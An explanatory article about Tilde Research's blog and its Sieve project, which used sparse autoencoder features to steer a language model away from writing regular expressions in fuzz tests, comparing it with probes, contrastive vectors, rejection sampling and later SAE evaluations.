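# The Tilde Research blog: sparse autoencoders, steering and applied interpretability

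## What is Tilde Research, and what does its blog publish?

Tilde Research is a small San Francisco company that studies how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work internally. Developers train such a model by having a program adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Nobody can then read off from the weights why the model gives one answer and not another, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Tilde wants to use the findings to change how models behave and to train them better, and it publishes much of this work on its blog. The best-known interpretability post there, *Sieve* (December 2024), deals with a model that kept writing regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text in code) where its users did not want them. By 2026 the blog had moved towards training models.

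### The company

Most directories, including Fast AI Jobs' *Tilde jobs, careers, and hiring context* and Simplify's *Tilde Research*, give 2024 as the founding year, while Startups.fm's *Tilde* gives 2020. The later date fits better with the blog, whose earliest datable post is *Sieve*. It is less clear who founded the company. The founders section of the Startups.fm profile is empty.

Dhruv Pai and Ben Keigwin both signed *Sieve* and *Aurora*, a 2026 paper by Dewulf, Pai and colleagues on a method for training models, though authorship alone does not make either of them a founder. An undated biography from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, a university lab, describes Pai as a second-year student of mathematics and computer science. Pai worked there mainly on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. *Sieve* has two other authors, Mason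 Wang and Adam Karvonen. Karvonen was an outside collaborator whose résumé also lists papers on how to measure the quality of sparse autoencoders, the tool *Sieve* relies on.

Tilde raised an $8 million seed round in July 2025. Khosla Ventures led it, according to *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates* from the company-news tracker Distill Intelligence. The tracker also lists Forgepoint Capital, Soma Capital, Timeless, Bain Capital Ventures and some unnamed researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as investors. It is not a careful source, since its feed for Tilde Research includes news of two unrelated businesses, the Latvian language-technology company Tilde and the agent platform Tilde.run. But Fast AI Jobs gives the same amount, and Simplify also mentions Khosla and backers from the two AI labs, so the main facts are probably right, unless the directories copied one another.

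The directories also differ on smaller details. Some put the office in Palo Alto rather than San Francisco. Built In's *Tilde* page lists ten employees, while Simplify lists 11 to 50.

Tilde Research's job adverts are the best guide to its purpose. Its *ML Researcher* advert describes the mission as building "moonshot, applied interpretability solutions" and says the company expects understanding models to improve throughput, performance and safety. Another advert, *ML Researcher (Internship and Full-time)*, also lists new architectures and "pretraining science". Fast AI Jobs calls Tilde an infrastructure company and leaves interpretability out of its summary. That description fits some of the releases but fits *Sieve* poorly.

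### Posts and code

Tilde's blog posts, and the code it has put on the sharing site GitHub, include the following.

- December 2024: *Sieve*, a post with code, used sparse autoencoders to suppress regular expressions in a model's output.
- With *Sieve*: Tilde Research released the sparse autoencoders it had trained for the project on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta.
- Undated, but no earlier than December 2024, since its sample output comes from Llama 3.3: Tilde Research's *Activault* is a tool for recording and storing what a model computes internally, with a blog post to explain it.
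- Undated, but after February 2025: the post "Sparsity is Cool" accompanies Tilde Research's *NSA*, an implementation of a design by the Chinese lab DeepSeek that lets a model consult only selected parts of a long text.
- Undated: MoMoE, which Distill Intelligence lists among the company's announcements, is code for models that use only some of their weights for each word.
- Undated: a position piece on interpretability, also in Distill Intelligence's list, argues that understanding models makes new architectures and capabilities possible.
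- May 2026: the *Aurora* post introduced an optimizer, the rule that decides how to change a model's weights at each step of training, and Dewulf and colleagues followed it with a paper on 26 June.

In June 2026, Tilde Research's GitHub page listed eleven repositories. Some, named Wall and Nitrobrew, are modified copies of other groups' training libraries.

### Activations and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The layers share a running activation called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this stream and adds the result back in.

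These lists take up a lot of space. One sample file in the documentation of *Activault* comes from a single point in one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. It covers 32 passages of 2,048 tokens each, with 8,192 numbers for every token, or about 537 million numbers for some 65,000 tokens. At two bytes a number, a billion tokens would take up roughly 16 terabytes for that layer alone, which is why a storage tool is useful. Tilde says Activault cuts the cost of managing activations by a factor of four to eight.

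Most entries in the list, called neurons, don't stand for a single concept. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as Korean text and web addresses. The usual explanation is superposition. Text contains far more concepts than a layer has neurons, but only a few concepts matter at any one token, so a model can represent each concept as a direction in the space of activations, with directions that overlap.

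A toy case shows how this works. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and must carry three concepts, A, B and C, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation rises when A is present and falls when B or C is, so it would be hard to tell what the neuron does by watching it alone. The concepts are represented by directions rather than by individual neurons.

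A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers train it on activations from a model whose own weights stay fixed. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, describe its work as two steps: it turns an activation into a longer list that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds the activation from that list. In symbols, for an activation x:

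z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It compares x with the pattern in each row of the matrix W_enc, shifts the results up or down by the bias b_enc, and applies the function f, which in the simplest version replaces every negative number with zero. The result, z, has one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary, and the size of the entry measures how strongly that feature is active. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of the active features' decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant b_dec.

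Training then looks for the matrices and biases that make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a high λ, fewer features are active at once and a person can read them more easily, but the rebuilt activation is less accurate. A low λ does the opposite, and no value of λ gives both a perfect reconstruction and a short list of active features.

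In the toy case, suppose an SAE has A, B and C as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns, with both biases at zero. If only B is present, at strength 2, then x = (−1, 1.73). Multiplying x by the encoder gives −1, 2 and −1. The function f sets the negatives to zero, leaving z = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder rebuilds x exactly. If A and B are both present, each at strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87) and z = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right two concepts are active, but at half their true strength. Overlapping directions can be read accurately only when few of them are active at once.

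Because the penalty depends on a feature's strength as well as its presence, an SAE can also lower its loss by slightly underestimating every feature's strength. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues redesigned the SAE with the side effects of this penalty in mind, and got a better trade-off between sparsity and faithful reconstruction than prevailing methods.

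Real SAEs are much larger than the toy. The example code for *Sieve* loads one from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Its dictionary has about 16,000 features, with an average of 71 active at a time. Tilde Research trained its own SAEs on activations from the residual stream at layers 8, 10 and 12 of the Llama model, using a billion tokens of Python code and code-related instructions. This took around nine hours of computing on A100s, a common data-centre chip, which is little by the standards of the field.

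Training produces unlabeled features. To find out what a feature responds to, a person or (often) another language model has to read the passages that activate it most and guess. The guess can be too narrow, because the sample leaves out quite different text that activates the feature more weakly. The dictionary may also split the concept a researcher wants across several features, or miss it.

### Steering

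Once a concept has a direction, a researcher can do more than watch it. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is the direction and α is the strength. α is positive to add the concept and negative to remove it. The later layers then compute from x′ instead of x. The weights do not change, so the model goes back to normal as soon as the addition stops.

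If an activation is x = (2, 1, 3) and a concept's direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, then the amount of the concept in x is their dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Steering with α = −2, which adds αd to x, gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The amount of the concept is now zero, and the third number is unchanged. Steering with α = −5 instead gives (−1, −3, 3), and the amount is −3. This goes past removing the concept and produces an activation that ordinary text may never produce. For this reason, strong steering tends to damage the rest of the output, and much of the skill in steering is choosing α.

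The formula does not care where d comes from. The code for *Sieve* accepts directions from three sources.

An SAE already provides d, the decoder direction of the chosen feature. Steering adds d to the original x, not to the reconstruction x̂, so the parts of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct are kept.

A linear probe is a simple classifier. A researcher collects activations, labels each one by whether the concept is present, and fits weights w and a bias b so that w · x + b is positive when it is present and negative otherwise. The weights w then serve as d. Training only optimizes w to separate the two groups, so w may pick out a by-product of the concept that the later layers ignore. In that case, the probe steers the model badly even though it detects the concept well.

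Contrastive activation addition (CAA) also needs labelled examples, but no training. The researcher averages the activations over examples that show the behaviour, then subtracts the average over examples that do not. If the averages are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 3), the direction is d = (2, 0, −1). This is quick, but the direction includes every difference between the two sets, even unwanted ones. If the programs with regular expressions also happen to be shorter than the programs without, the direction will partly represent shortness.

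With a probe or CAA, someone must decide in advance what to look for and gather the examples. In *Sieve*'s test runs, the probes took longer than the other methods because the code first had to generate the examples and then train on them. An SAE needs no labels and offers thousands of candidate directions, but someone has to train it beforehand and then find the right feature.

Researchers can't easily tell in advance which source will give the better direction. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda compared SAE features with existing steering vectors on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. For anger, they found a single SAE feature that improved on the existing vector. For weddings, they could only partly interpret the existing vector, and the SAE's reconstruction of it steered slightly worse than the original.

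## How did Sieve stop a model from writing regular expressions?

*Sieve* addressed a problem at Benchify, a startup that wanted a language model to write fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program many varied inputs to see whether any break it. Benchify wanted these tests written without regular expressions (regexes), but the model kept using them. Karvonen, who worked as an independent consultant from September 2024 to January 2025, spotted the problem and thought interpretability could solve it.

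A model might put regexes in a fuzz test because one short pattern can describe many inputs. For a program that reads dates, the pattern `\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}` stands for four digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and two more digits, which covers 100 million possible inputs. Without a regex, the test has to build each date from a random year, month and day, which takes more code.

Benchify had already tried the obvious fixes. Marks, an interpretability researcher who has published with Karvonen, recounts in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that the task came with long, complicated instructions, and the models had trouble following them all. Changing the prompt to deal with the regexes made the model misbehave in other ways. Pai reported that repeating the ban right before the model started writing didn't help either, though Pai called this circumstantial evidence. Benchify also tried having a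 second model rewrite the answers, but dropped that too. Marks gives no reason, but rewriting means paying to generate every test twice, and the second model can introduce its own mistakes.

Steering avoids the competition between instructions because it leaves the prompt unchanged and shifts the model's activations along one direction related to regexes.

### From a feature to an intervention

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a later project that applies SAEs to Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a common way to find that direction. Researchers run the SAE on examples with the behaviour and examples without it, in this case programs that contain regexes and programs that don't, and pick the features whose activations differ most between the two groups. This usually takes fewer labelled examples than training a probe, because ranking existing features is easier than fitting a new weight for every number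 in the activation.

A feature that is active on regexes may still have little influence on whether the model writes them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do this kind of research, checks for that influence by steering with the feature, which means adding its decoder direction while the model runs, and comparing the output with what the model wrote without steering.

After a feature is chosen, *Sieve* attaches a small function to one layer of the model. For each token, the function calculates how active the feature is and shifts the activation along the feature's decoder direction by a corresponding amount. Marks points out that this takes less computation than running the whole SAE. The Gemma SAE has about 16,000 features, so checking one takes a single dot product per token, compared with about 16,000 for the full encoder.

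*Sieve* detects the regex with the SAE feature's encoder row and steers with that feature's decoder direction. With CAA or a probe, a single vector usually has to serve for both.

Tilde Research's code offers three versions of SAE steering:

- Constant steering makes the same shift at every token, whatever the model is writing.
- Conditional steering per token checks the feature at each token and shifts the activation only where the feature is active.
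- Conditional steering per input presumably makes one decision for the whole input, and then steers throughout or not at all.

The README describes both conditional versions only as "activation-dependent", so this account of the difference between them rests on their names.

A worked example shows why the choice matters. The Gemma Scope SAEs have a learned threshold for each feature, and any activation below it counts as zero. A simple rule for steering per token is then:

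z = w · x + b if this is above θ, and 0 otherwise

x′ = x − s z d

Here x is the token's activation, w and b are the feature's encoder row and bias, θ is its threshold, d is its decoder direction and s is the steering strength. The numbers that follow are invented. Both w and d are (0.6, 0.8, 0), with b = 0, θ = 1.5 and s = 1.

Suppose the model has just written `import re`, the line that loads Python's regex module, and the activation at `re` is x = (4, 2, 1). The feature's activation is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, which is above the threshold, so the code subtracts 4d, or (2.4, 3.2, 0), leaving x′ = (1.6, −1.2, 1). x′ has no component along the regex direction, and the later layers use x′ in place of x.

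A few lines later, the model writes `assert`, a word found in almost any test, and the activation is (1, −0.5, 2). The dot product is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so z is zero and the code changes nothing.

Constant steering has to use one setting for both tokens. This table gives the amount of the regex direction at each token under different settings:

| Steering | At `re` | At `assert` |
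|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.2 |
| Conditional per token, s = 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Constant, subtracting 4d | 0 | −3.8 |
| Constant, subtracting d | 3 | −0.8 |

Subtracting 4d removes the regex signal but moves `assert` far from its original position, while subtracting only d moves `assert` less but leaves most of the regex signal.

A fuzz test may run to hundreds of tokens, most of them unrelated to regexes. Constant steering disturbs all of them to fix a few. The disturbances can also build up, since a transformer uses the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering a model towards refusing harmful requests lowered its scores on general benchmarks.

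The condition doesn't have to come from an SAE. Three months before *Sieve*, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation* introduced a method that checks a model's activations and steers only when a rule applies, such as refusing if the input is about hate speech. So if conditional SAE steering does better than a constant CAA vector, some of the improvement may come from the condition rather than the SAE.

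Conditional steering also depends on a good detector. If the feature misses a regex, the model isn't steered away from writing it. If the feature is also active on other text patterns, such as the wildcard in `*.txt`, the steering will disturb harmless code. Steering changes only what the model writes next, so a feature that becomes active halfway through a regex is too late to prevent it.

Per-input steering has another problem in a case like Benchify's. The prompt forbids regexes, and the feature may activate on that instruction. The code would then steer every Benchify request from start to finish, much as constant steering does, and would leave only unrelated requests unsteered.

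### The models and their SAEs

*Sieve* tested the method on two models, a small Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The experiment almost certainly used Gemma 2 2B, although the settings in Tilde Research's code name `google/gemma-2b-it`, a first-generation Gemma model. The code loads a layer 8 SAE from Gemma Scope, whose SAEs are for Gemma 2. This SAE wouldn't fit the older model, because an activation has 2,048 numbers in that model and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. The SAE also comes from the base version of the model, before Google trained it to follow instructions. If *Sieve* steered the instruction-following version, as the "it" in the name suggests, the SAE's features may have fitted it slightly less well.

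For Llama, the team used the SAEs it had trained on Python code. In *sieve_coding*, the page that accompanies the released files, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) say the training text came from Python questions and answers on the programming site Stack Overflow and a collection of about 143,000 tested Python exercises. They advise against using the SAEs for general purposes because the training text was so narrow. This narrowness helped *Sieve*, because an SAE has a limited number of features, and one trained only on code doesn't use any of them for poetry or medicine.

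The Llama SAEs also use a different rule for which features are active. They are TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero. Karvonen and colleagues give k as 64 and 512, presumably for two versions. With k = 64, a weak regex feature is set to zero whenever 64 other features are stronger. A function that calculates only the regex feature can't rank it against the others, so the low-compute method of checking one feature needs its own cut-off here.

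Training these SAEs was quick, but storing the activations for such a job takes a lot of space. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a billion tokens come to about 25 terabytes across the three layers. A team can avoid storing them by running the language model again whenever it trains an SAE, but this wastes computation if it wants to try several versions. Three layers with two values of k would already require six SAEs.

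*Activault*, a storage tool Tilde released separately, deals with this problem, though its README doesn't mention *Sieve*. It runs the language model once and uploads the activations to S3, Amazon's online storage service, or to a compatible service. Tilde says that local disks are expensive and fill up quickly, and that a simple upload to S3 is slow to write and read. *Activault* groups the activations into large files and downloads the next files while the SAE trains on the current one, so the chip doesn't sit idle. It also saves the tokens next to their activations, so researchers can look up the text a feature responds to without running the model again. In the README, Tilde warns that a careless job can still be slow and expensive, and advises users to keep their computers and storage in the same data centre.

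The idea is older than *Activault*, which credits an earlier project called sache. *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, a post about training SAEs from S3, reports that Amazon's ordinary disk storage was more expensive than S3. Stored copies cost about $1.71 per terabyte per day, or around $43 a day for the 25 terabytes above, and a fast disk added about $11 a day. The post also describes training a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training ran at about 17,500 tokens a second, or about 16 hours for a billion tokens. The card was the bottleneck in that case, so faster storage would not have helped.

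### Tests and results

*Sieve* compares SAE steering with steering by CAA and by linear probes, at a range of strengths. Tilde Research's code counts how often regexes appear in the output and uses a language model to grade the quality of the tests. It also compares how well the SAE's encoder vectors, the CAA vectors and the probes detect regexes without steering.

The code also checks general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. MMLU is a useful test of constant steering, which alters the model's activations on every question, but a weak test of conditional steering. A regex feature should almost never be active on a question about law or history, so conditional steering should hardly change the model's answers, even if it damages the code the model writes. The grades for the fuzz tests are better evidence of such damage.

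Tilde Research reports that the SAE methods achieved "Pareto dominance". One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In an invented example, method A leaves regexes in 5% of tests and scores 80 for quality, method B leaves them in 5% and scores 70, and method C leaves them in 2% and scores 60. A dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other, because C leaves regexes in fewer tests and A scores higher for quality.

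Each steering method produces one such result for each strength. The best results form a curve, the Pareto frontier, which shows how much quality falls as the method removes more regexes. If the SAE methods dominate, their curve is at least as good as the others at every point. That is a stronger result than a win at one setting, which could come from choosing a good strength for the SAE and a poor one for the probe.

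Dominance doesn't tell you the size of the gap, since a curve that is slightly better everywhere also dominates. The README shows the frontiers as charts but gives no numbers for regex rates, test quality or detector precision. Karvonen's résumé describes the SAE as "convincingly beating baseline methods", but Karvonen is one of the authors.

*Sieve* ran too few generations to detect small differences between methods. The README reports 200 per method, which took about eight hours on one GPU. That is 2.4 minutes each, which is slow for such small models, so the team probably ran 200 at each of several steering strengths. If 20 of 200 generations contain a regex, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. A sample of this size can show that steering has removed most of the regexes, but it can't reliably distinguish a method that leaves them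 in 10% of generations from one that leaves them in 13%.

Marks found the result partly surprising. Steering with SAE features often has unintended effects, and Marks had expected more of them here. Marks had also expected a carefully written prompt to give finer control than steering. The probes' poor performance was easier to explain, since it is hard to collect programs that differ only in their use of regexes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) likewise reports that removing SAE features prevented regexes better than the baselines did where labelled data was scarce.

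## Did Sieve show that sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

*Sieve* showed that SAE steering beat two other kinds of steering on one task. It did not compare SAE steering with the simplest remedy, which is to discard any test that contains a regex and generate another. Later studies of other tasks have mostly found that SAEs do no better than simpler methods. The clearest exception is a system for detecting personal data at the Japanese company Rakuten.

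Marks was enthusiastic at first. In a discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where AI safety researchers publish and comment, Marks wrote that *Sieve*, if its claims were true, was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice. Benchify already had the problem before anyone looked for a use for SAEs.

Marks attributed the result to scarce labelled data as well as to the small side effects of steering. The scarcity was also a bit surprising, because Marks had often argued that interpretability would be most useful where something about a task prevents people from collecting good labels. It would be hard, for example, to label whether a model believes what it writes. But anyone can check whether a program contains a regex, and Marks called collecting well-matched programs "tricky and annoying" rather than "structurally difficult".

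A researcher might get such data by asking a large model to write the same date test twice, once with a regex and once with ordinary string methods, and repeating this for several hundred programs. Marks guessed, without much confidence, that someone skilled at this could train probes that beat the SAE, and gave about a 30% chance that the authors had just been unlucky with their data. Even then, the SAE would have saved them some work, at least for Gemma, since they could download one for that model.

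The small side effects are less puzzling for conditional steering, which acts only on some inputs. As another participant pointed out, an instruction in the prompt is present for every input. But Tilde Research lists a conditional version only for the SAE, and its code by default compares the SAE methods with a constant steering vector. A fairer comparison would use a conditional CAA vector or a conditional probe.

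Marks also guessed that the problem would go away with larger models, because they follow long, detailed instructions better. *Sieve* couldn't test this guess, since both of its models were small. Steering might still be useful against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules.

### Rejection sampling

One reader asked why Benchify couldn't just detect regexes in the output and generate again, which is called rejection sampling. The check is easy to write because a Python program normally needs the line `import re` to use a regex, so a text search will catch most cases. *Sieve*'s code already includes a check that counts regexes to score each method.

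Rejection sampling would probably do well on *Sieve*'s measures. Every accepted test would be free of any regex the check can detect, and there would be no damage from steering because the model's activations would be unchanged. It would require extra computation, which neither the regex rate nor the quality grade measures.

If the model breaks a rule with probability p, and attempts are independent, the average number of attempts per success is 1/(1 − p). With n independent rules, each broken with probability p, the average is 1/(1 − p)ⁿ. A participant in the discussion calculated this for failure rates of 10% and 1%, with one rule and with twenty. The table adds a 50% rate and a case with five rules.

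| How often the model breaks each rule | 1 rule | 5 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 32 | about 1 million |

A steering method that cuts each rule's failure rate from 10% to 1% saves only about a tenth of the attempts when there is one rule, but most of them when there are twenty. The participant concluded that the number of attempts rejection sampling needs grows quickly with the number of rules. But Benchify's prompt worked well enough for everything except regexes, so the one-rule case is the relevant one. Steering against twenty behaviours at once would also interfere with the model much more than steering against one.

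It is not clear how often Benchify's model used regexes, and Marks wondered whether the rate was too high for rejection sampling to work. The average rate could also be misleading. Suppose the model uses a regex half the time on average. If the rate is the same for every program, rejection sampling takes two attempts on average. If the rate is 10% for half of the programs and 90% for the others, it takes 1.11 attempts for the first group and 10 for the second, or about 5.6 overall. The model might almost never write a test without a regex for some programs, and steering would have a real advantage on those.

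Karvonen replied that rejection sampling was "a strong baseline that we hadn't considered" and would probably perform well, but agreed with Marks that it would have to regenerate whole blocks of code, not single lines. By the time a model writes a line with a regex, the code before it is often already written for that approach. That code may lack the modules or variables that another approach would need, so replacing only the line would produce another regex or broken code.

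This means each rejection takes more compute, but the table's figures are already based on every attempt starting from scratch. The actual compute could be lower, because a program often has `import re` near the top and the check could stop the attempt there.

Karvonen's other point is a better defence of steering. The team was looking for more problems from companies, especially ones where string matching can't tell success from failure. For example, if a company wanted readable tests, a text search couldn't enforce this, and rejection sampling would need a person or another model to judge every attempt. Steering might take less work there. *Sieve* doesn't show whether it would succeed, because string matching can find the target it tested.

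Conmy had suggested a less compute-intensive variant to Pai on 1 December 2024, two weeks before the post came out. About every 100 tokens, the system would check whether the model had just used a regex. If it had, the system would go back about 100 tokens, insert a comment such as `# Don't use regex here`, and let the model continue. Pai called this a reasonable baseline but said that the resampling would take a lot of compute and that the comment would be hard to insert usefully. Pai also doubted that the comment would work much better than repeating the ban just before the model started writing, which hadn't helped.

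Going back may take less extra computation than Pai feared. Software that runs language models can keep its intermediate results for earlier tokens (KV caching), so it doesn't need to process the whole prompt again. For a 500-token test, going back 100 tokens once would add about 20% to the number of tokens the model generates. Even if the model ignored the comment, it would get another chance to write the passage without a regex, as in ordinary rejection sampling.

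Marks urged the team to run the comparison unless Benchify had a practical reason against it. The first step would take little work because *Sieve*'s code already generates tests without steering. A researcher could discard the ones with regexes and grade the rest, as long as enough were left.

### Benchify did not deploy it

Marks also wanted to know whether Benchify would put the system into production or find a problem nobody had noticed. Karvonen answered that Benchify had not deployed it because the company was prioritizing parts of its product unrelated to machine learning. *Sieve* was therefore never tested in production, though this isn't evidence that the method failed.

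Production use would also have required engineering work. The demonstration used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is convenient for experiments but much slower than software that companies use to serve models, such as vLLM. One participant proposed building the steering into the model as an extra, mostly empty layer, so that vLLM would treat it as an ordinary model with one more layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this would add roughly 3% to the computation, much less than regenerating half of the tests.

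Benchify cared about how reliable the tests were, which a deployment would have measured. The company disliked regexes because tests that used them were more likely to report a fault where there was none. Tests with string methods were more reliable, even if they covered fewer cases. The regex rate was therefore a proxy for reliability, and a method could remove every regex without making the tests much more reliable.

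No other group appears to have published a replication. Tilde Research says its code can reproduce the reported results, but a replication that only ran this code would use the same baselines. The code would also need some repairs for the Llama experiment, because the released version disables the line that selects the Llama feature.

### Later tests of steering

AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, compared steering methods on many concepts, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and the steering method has to make it include a concept such as baseball in its answer. As Jørgensen and Hansen explain in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), another language model then scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it sharply.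 An answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a fluent poem that never mentions baseball gets 0.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further). SAEs were not competitive. They also did worse than other methods at detecting concepts, where the difference of averages that CAA uses was one of the best methods.

This is a serious result against SAE steering in general, but AxBench differs from *Sieve* in that it adds concepts to answers, while *Sieve* removes one. Conditional steering would make little sense in AxBench, because the baseball feature would not be expected to be active in a poem about something else. The prompts in AxBench also contain one simple instruction, while Benchify's prompt failed because it contained so many. Still, AxBench suggests that prompting is the better choice wherever it works, even for small models.

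Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench had used badly chosen features. AxBench relied on labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and those labels may not describe what a feature does when used for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and the tags users had given those posts.

For each feature and tag, they measured the share of a post's tokens at which the feature was active. If the share passed a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting that the post had the tag. A feature scored well if it picked out most of the posts with the tag and few of the others. They dropped tags with too few posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They tried 20 steering strengths for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features.

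With these changes, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. It matched LoRA on several forums. It still fell short of prompting.

This comparison somewhat favors the SAE. In AxBench, the concept is chosen first and a feature must then be found for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they had found good features. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and the new ones were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. But easier concepts can't explain the whole gain, because SAE steering scored nearly as high as prompting for including the concept, while with Neuronpedia's labels it scored far lower than prompting.

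The study supports choosing a feature carefully, as *Sieve* did, but it offers little evidence about scarce labels, because Jørgensen and Hansen had large collections of tagged posts. They were also doubtful about using feature steering in products, describing it as "controlled damage" to the model. They saw more use for it in research, as a way to check whether a feature's label is right.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, and compared how easy the features were to interpret with how well they worked for steering. They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's prediction of the next token. This improved steering by about 52% over the best earlier selection method of its kind, and among the selected features, interpretability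 no longer correlated with steering performance. A feature that is plainly about regexes may therefore not be the best one for suppressing them.

An earlier result on removal is closer to what *Sieve* did. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that Farrell and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons by fixing the values of related SAE features, and found this less effective than the baselines. But a body of knowledge is a much broader target than a regex, and probably involves many more features.

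### Later tests of detection

SAEs might also have an advantage at detecting regexes when labels are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this idea on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, the researchers trained a small classifier on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations.

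Trying many SAEs and reporting only the best could easily make them look good, so the researchers chose a method for each task before seeing any test results. They trained every method, picked the one that did best on a validation set, and only then measured it on the test set. If SAEs are useful, adding SAE probes to the options should raise the final score. With plenty of data, the researchers picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. They then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and adding SAE probes did not improve the average score at any training set size.

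This weakens the claim that SAEs have an advantage when labels are scarce. The regex result may still hold, since SAE probes performed best on some individual datasets and regexes could be a similar case. The probes also read only the last token of each text, while *Sieve* has to detect regexes as the model writes them. The study didn't test steering, so an SAE feature could still steer better than a probe that detects regexes equally well.

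The study also shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. When the researchers let SAE probes use all the tokens in a text, the probes beat ordinary last-token methods 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the ordinary methods a good way to use all the tokens, the figure dropped to 8.7%. *Sieve*'s advantage might shrink similarly against a probe trained on a better dataset or a conditional CAA vector.

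Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results in March 2025 and made SAE research a lower priority. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, cites the team's finding in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) that SAE probes generalized worse than ordinary ones to data unlike their training data. One defender of the results argued that SAEs should have done better if they split activations into a complete set of clear concepts. Marks disagreed and expected that even a perfect SAE might not help probes much. That seems right for a task with enough labels, because an ordinary probe can then find the relevant direction without an SAE.

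Marks had nevertheless become more cautious about SAEs, partly because simple baselines had done about as well on other tasks. For example, Marks and colleagues had successfully used SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. The objection about rejection sampling is similar, since in both cases the unwanted content was visible in the text.

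Goodfire's work with Rakuten is the closest later case to *Sieve*, and its results favoured SAEs. Rakuten wanted to filter personal data, such as names and addresses, out of English and Japanese messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire couldn't train on real messages, so it trained on synthetic ones. As with *Sieve*, good labels were hard to get, the target was narrow and the system had to make a decision at each token.

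Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then compared probes on its features with probes on the raw activations. On real messages, the SAE probes found more of the personal data, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real text. They did worse than activation probes mainly on English-only data. Goodfire was surprised that SAE probes ever did better, and suggested that the gap between training and real data was larger than in earlier studies and that its smaller SAE might have generalized better.

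Probing also did much better than asking the same Llama model to find the personal data. The F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, was 96% for the SAE probe and 51% for the prompted model. But a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire acknowledged that fine-tuning is better for some uses, and argued that probes are easier to extend because a company can add new ones without retraining the rest.

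Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, whereas Benchify never deployed *Sieve*. However, the probes only detect personal data and don't steer the model. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* had also promoted steering as potentially much more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning alone. According to a note added to that post in February 2026, the company has deprecated its SAE demo and the accompanying API.

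## How has Tilde applied interpretability to training models?

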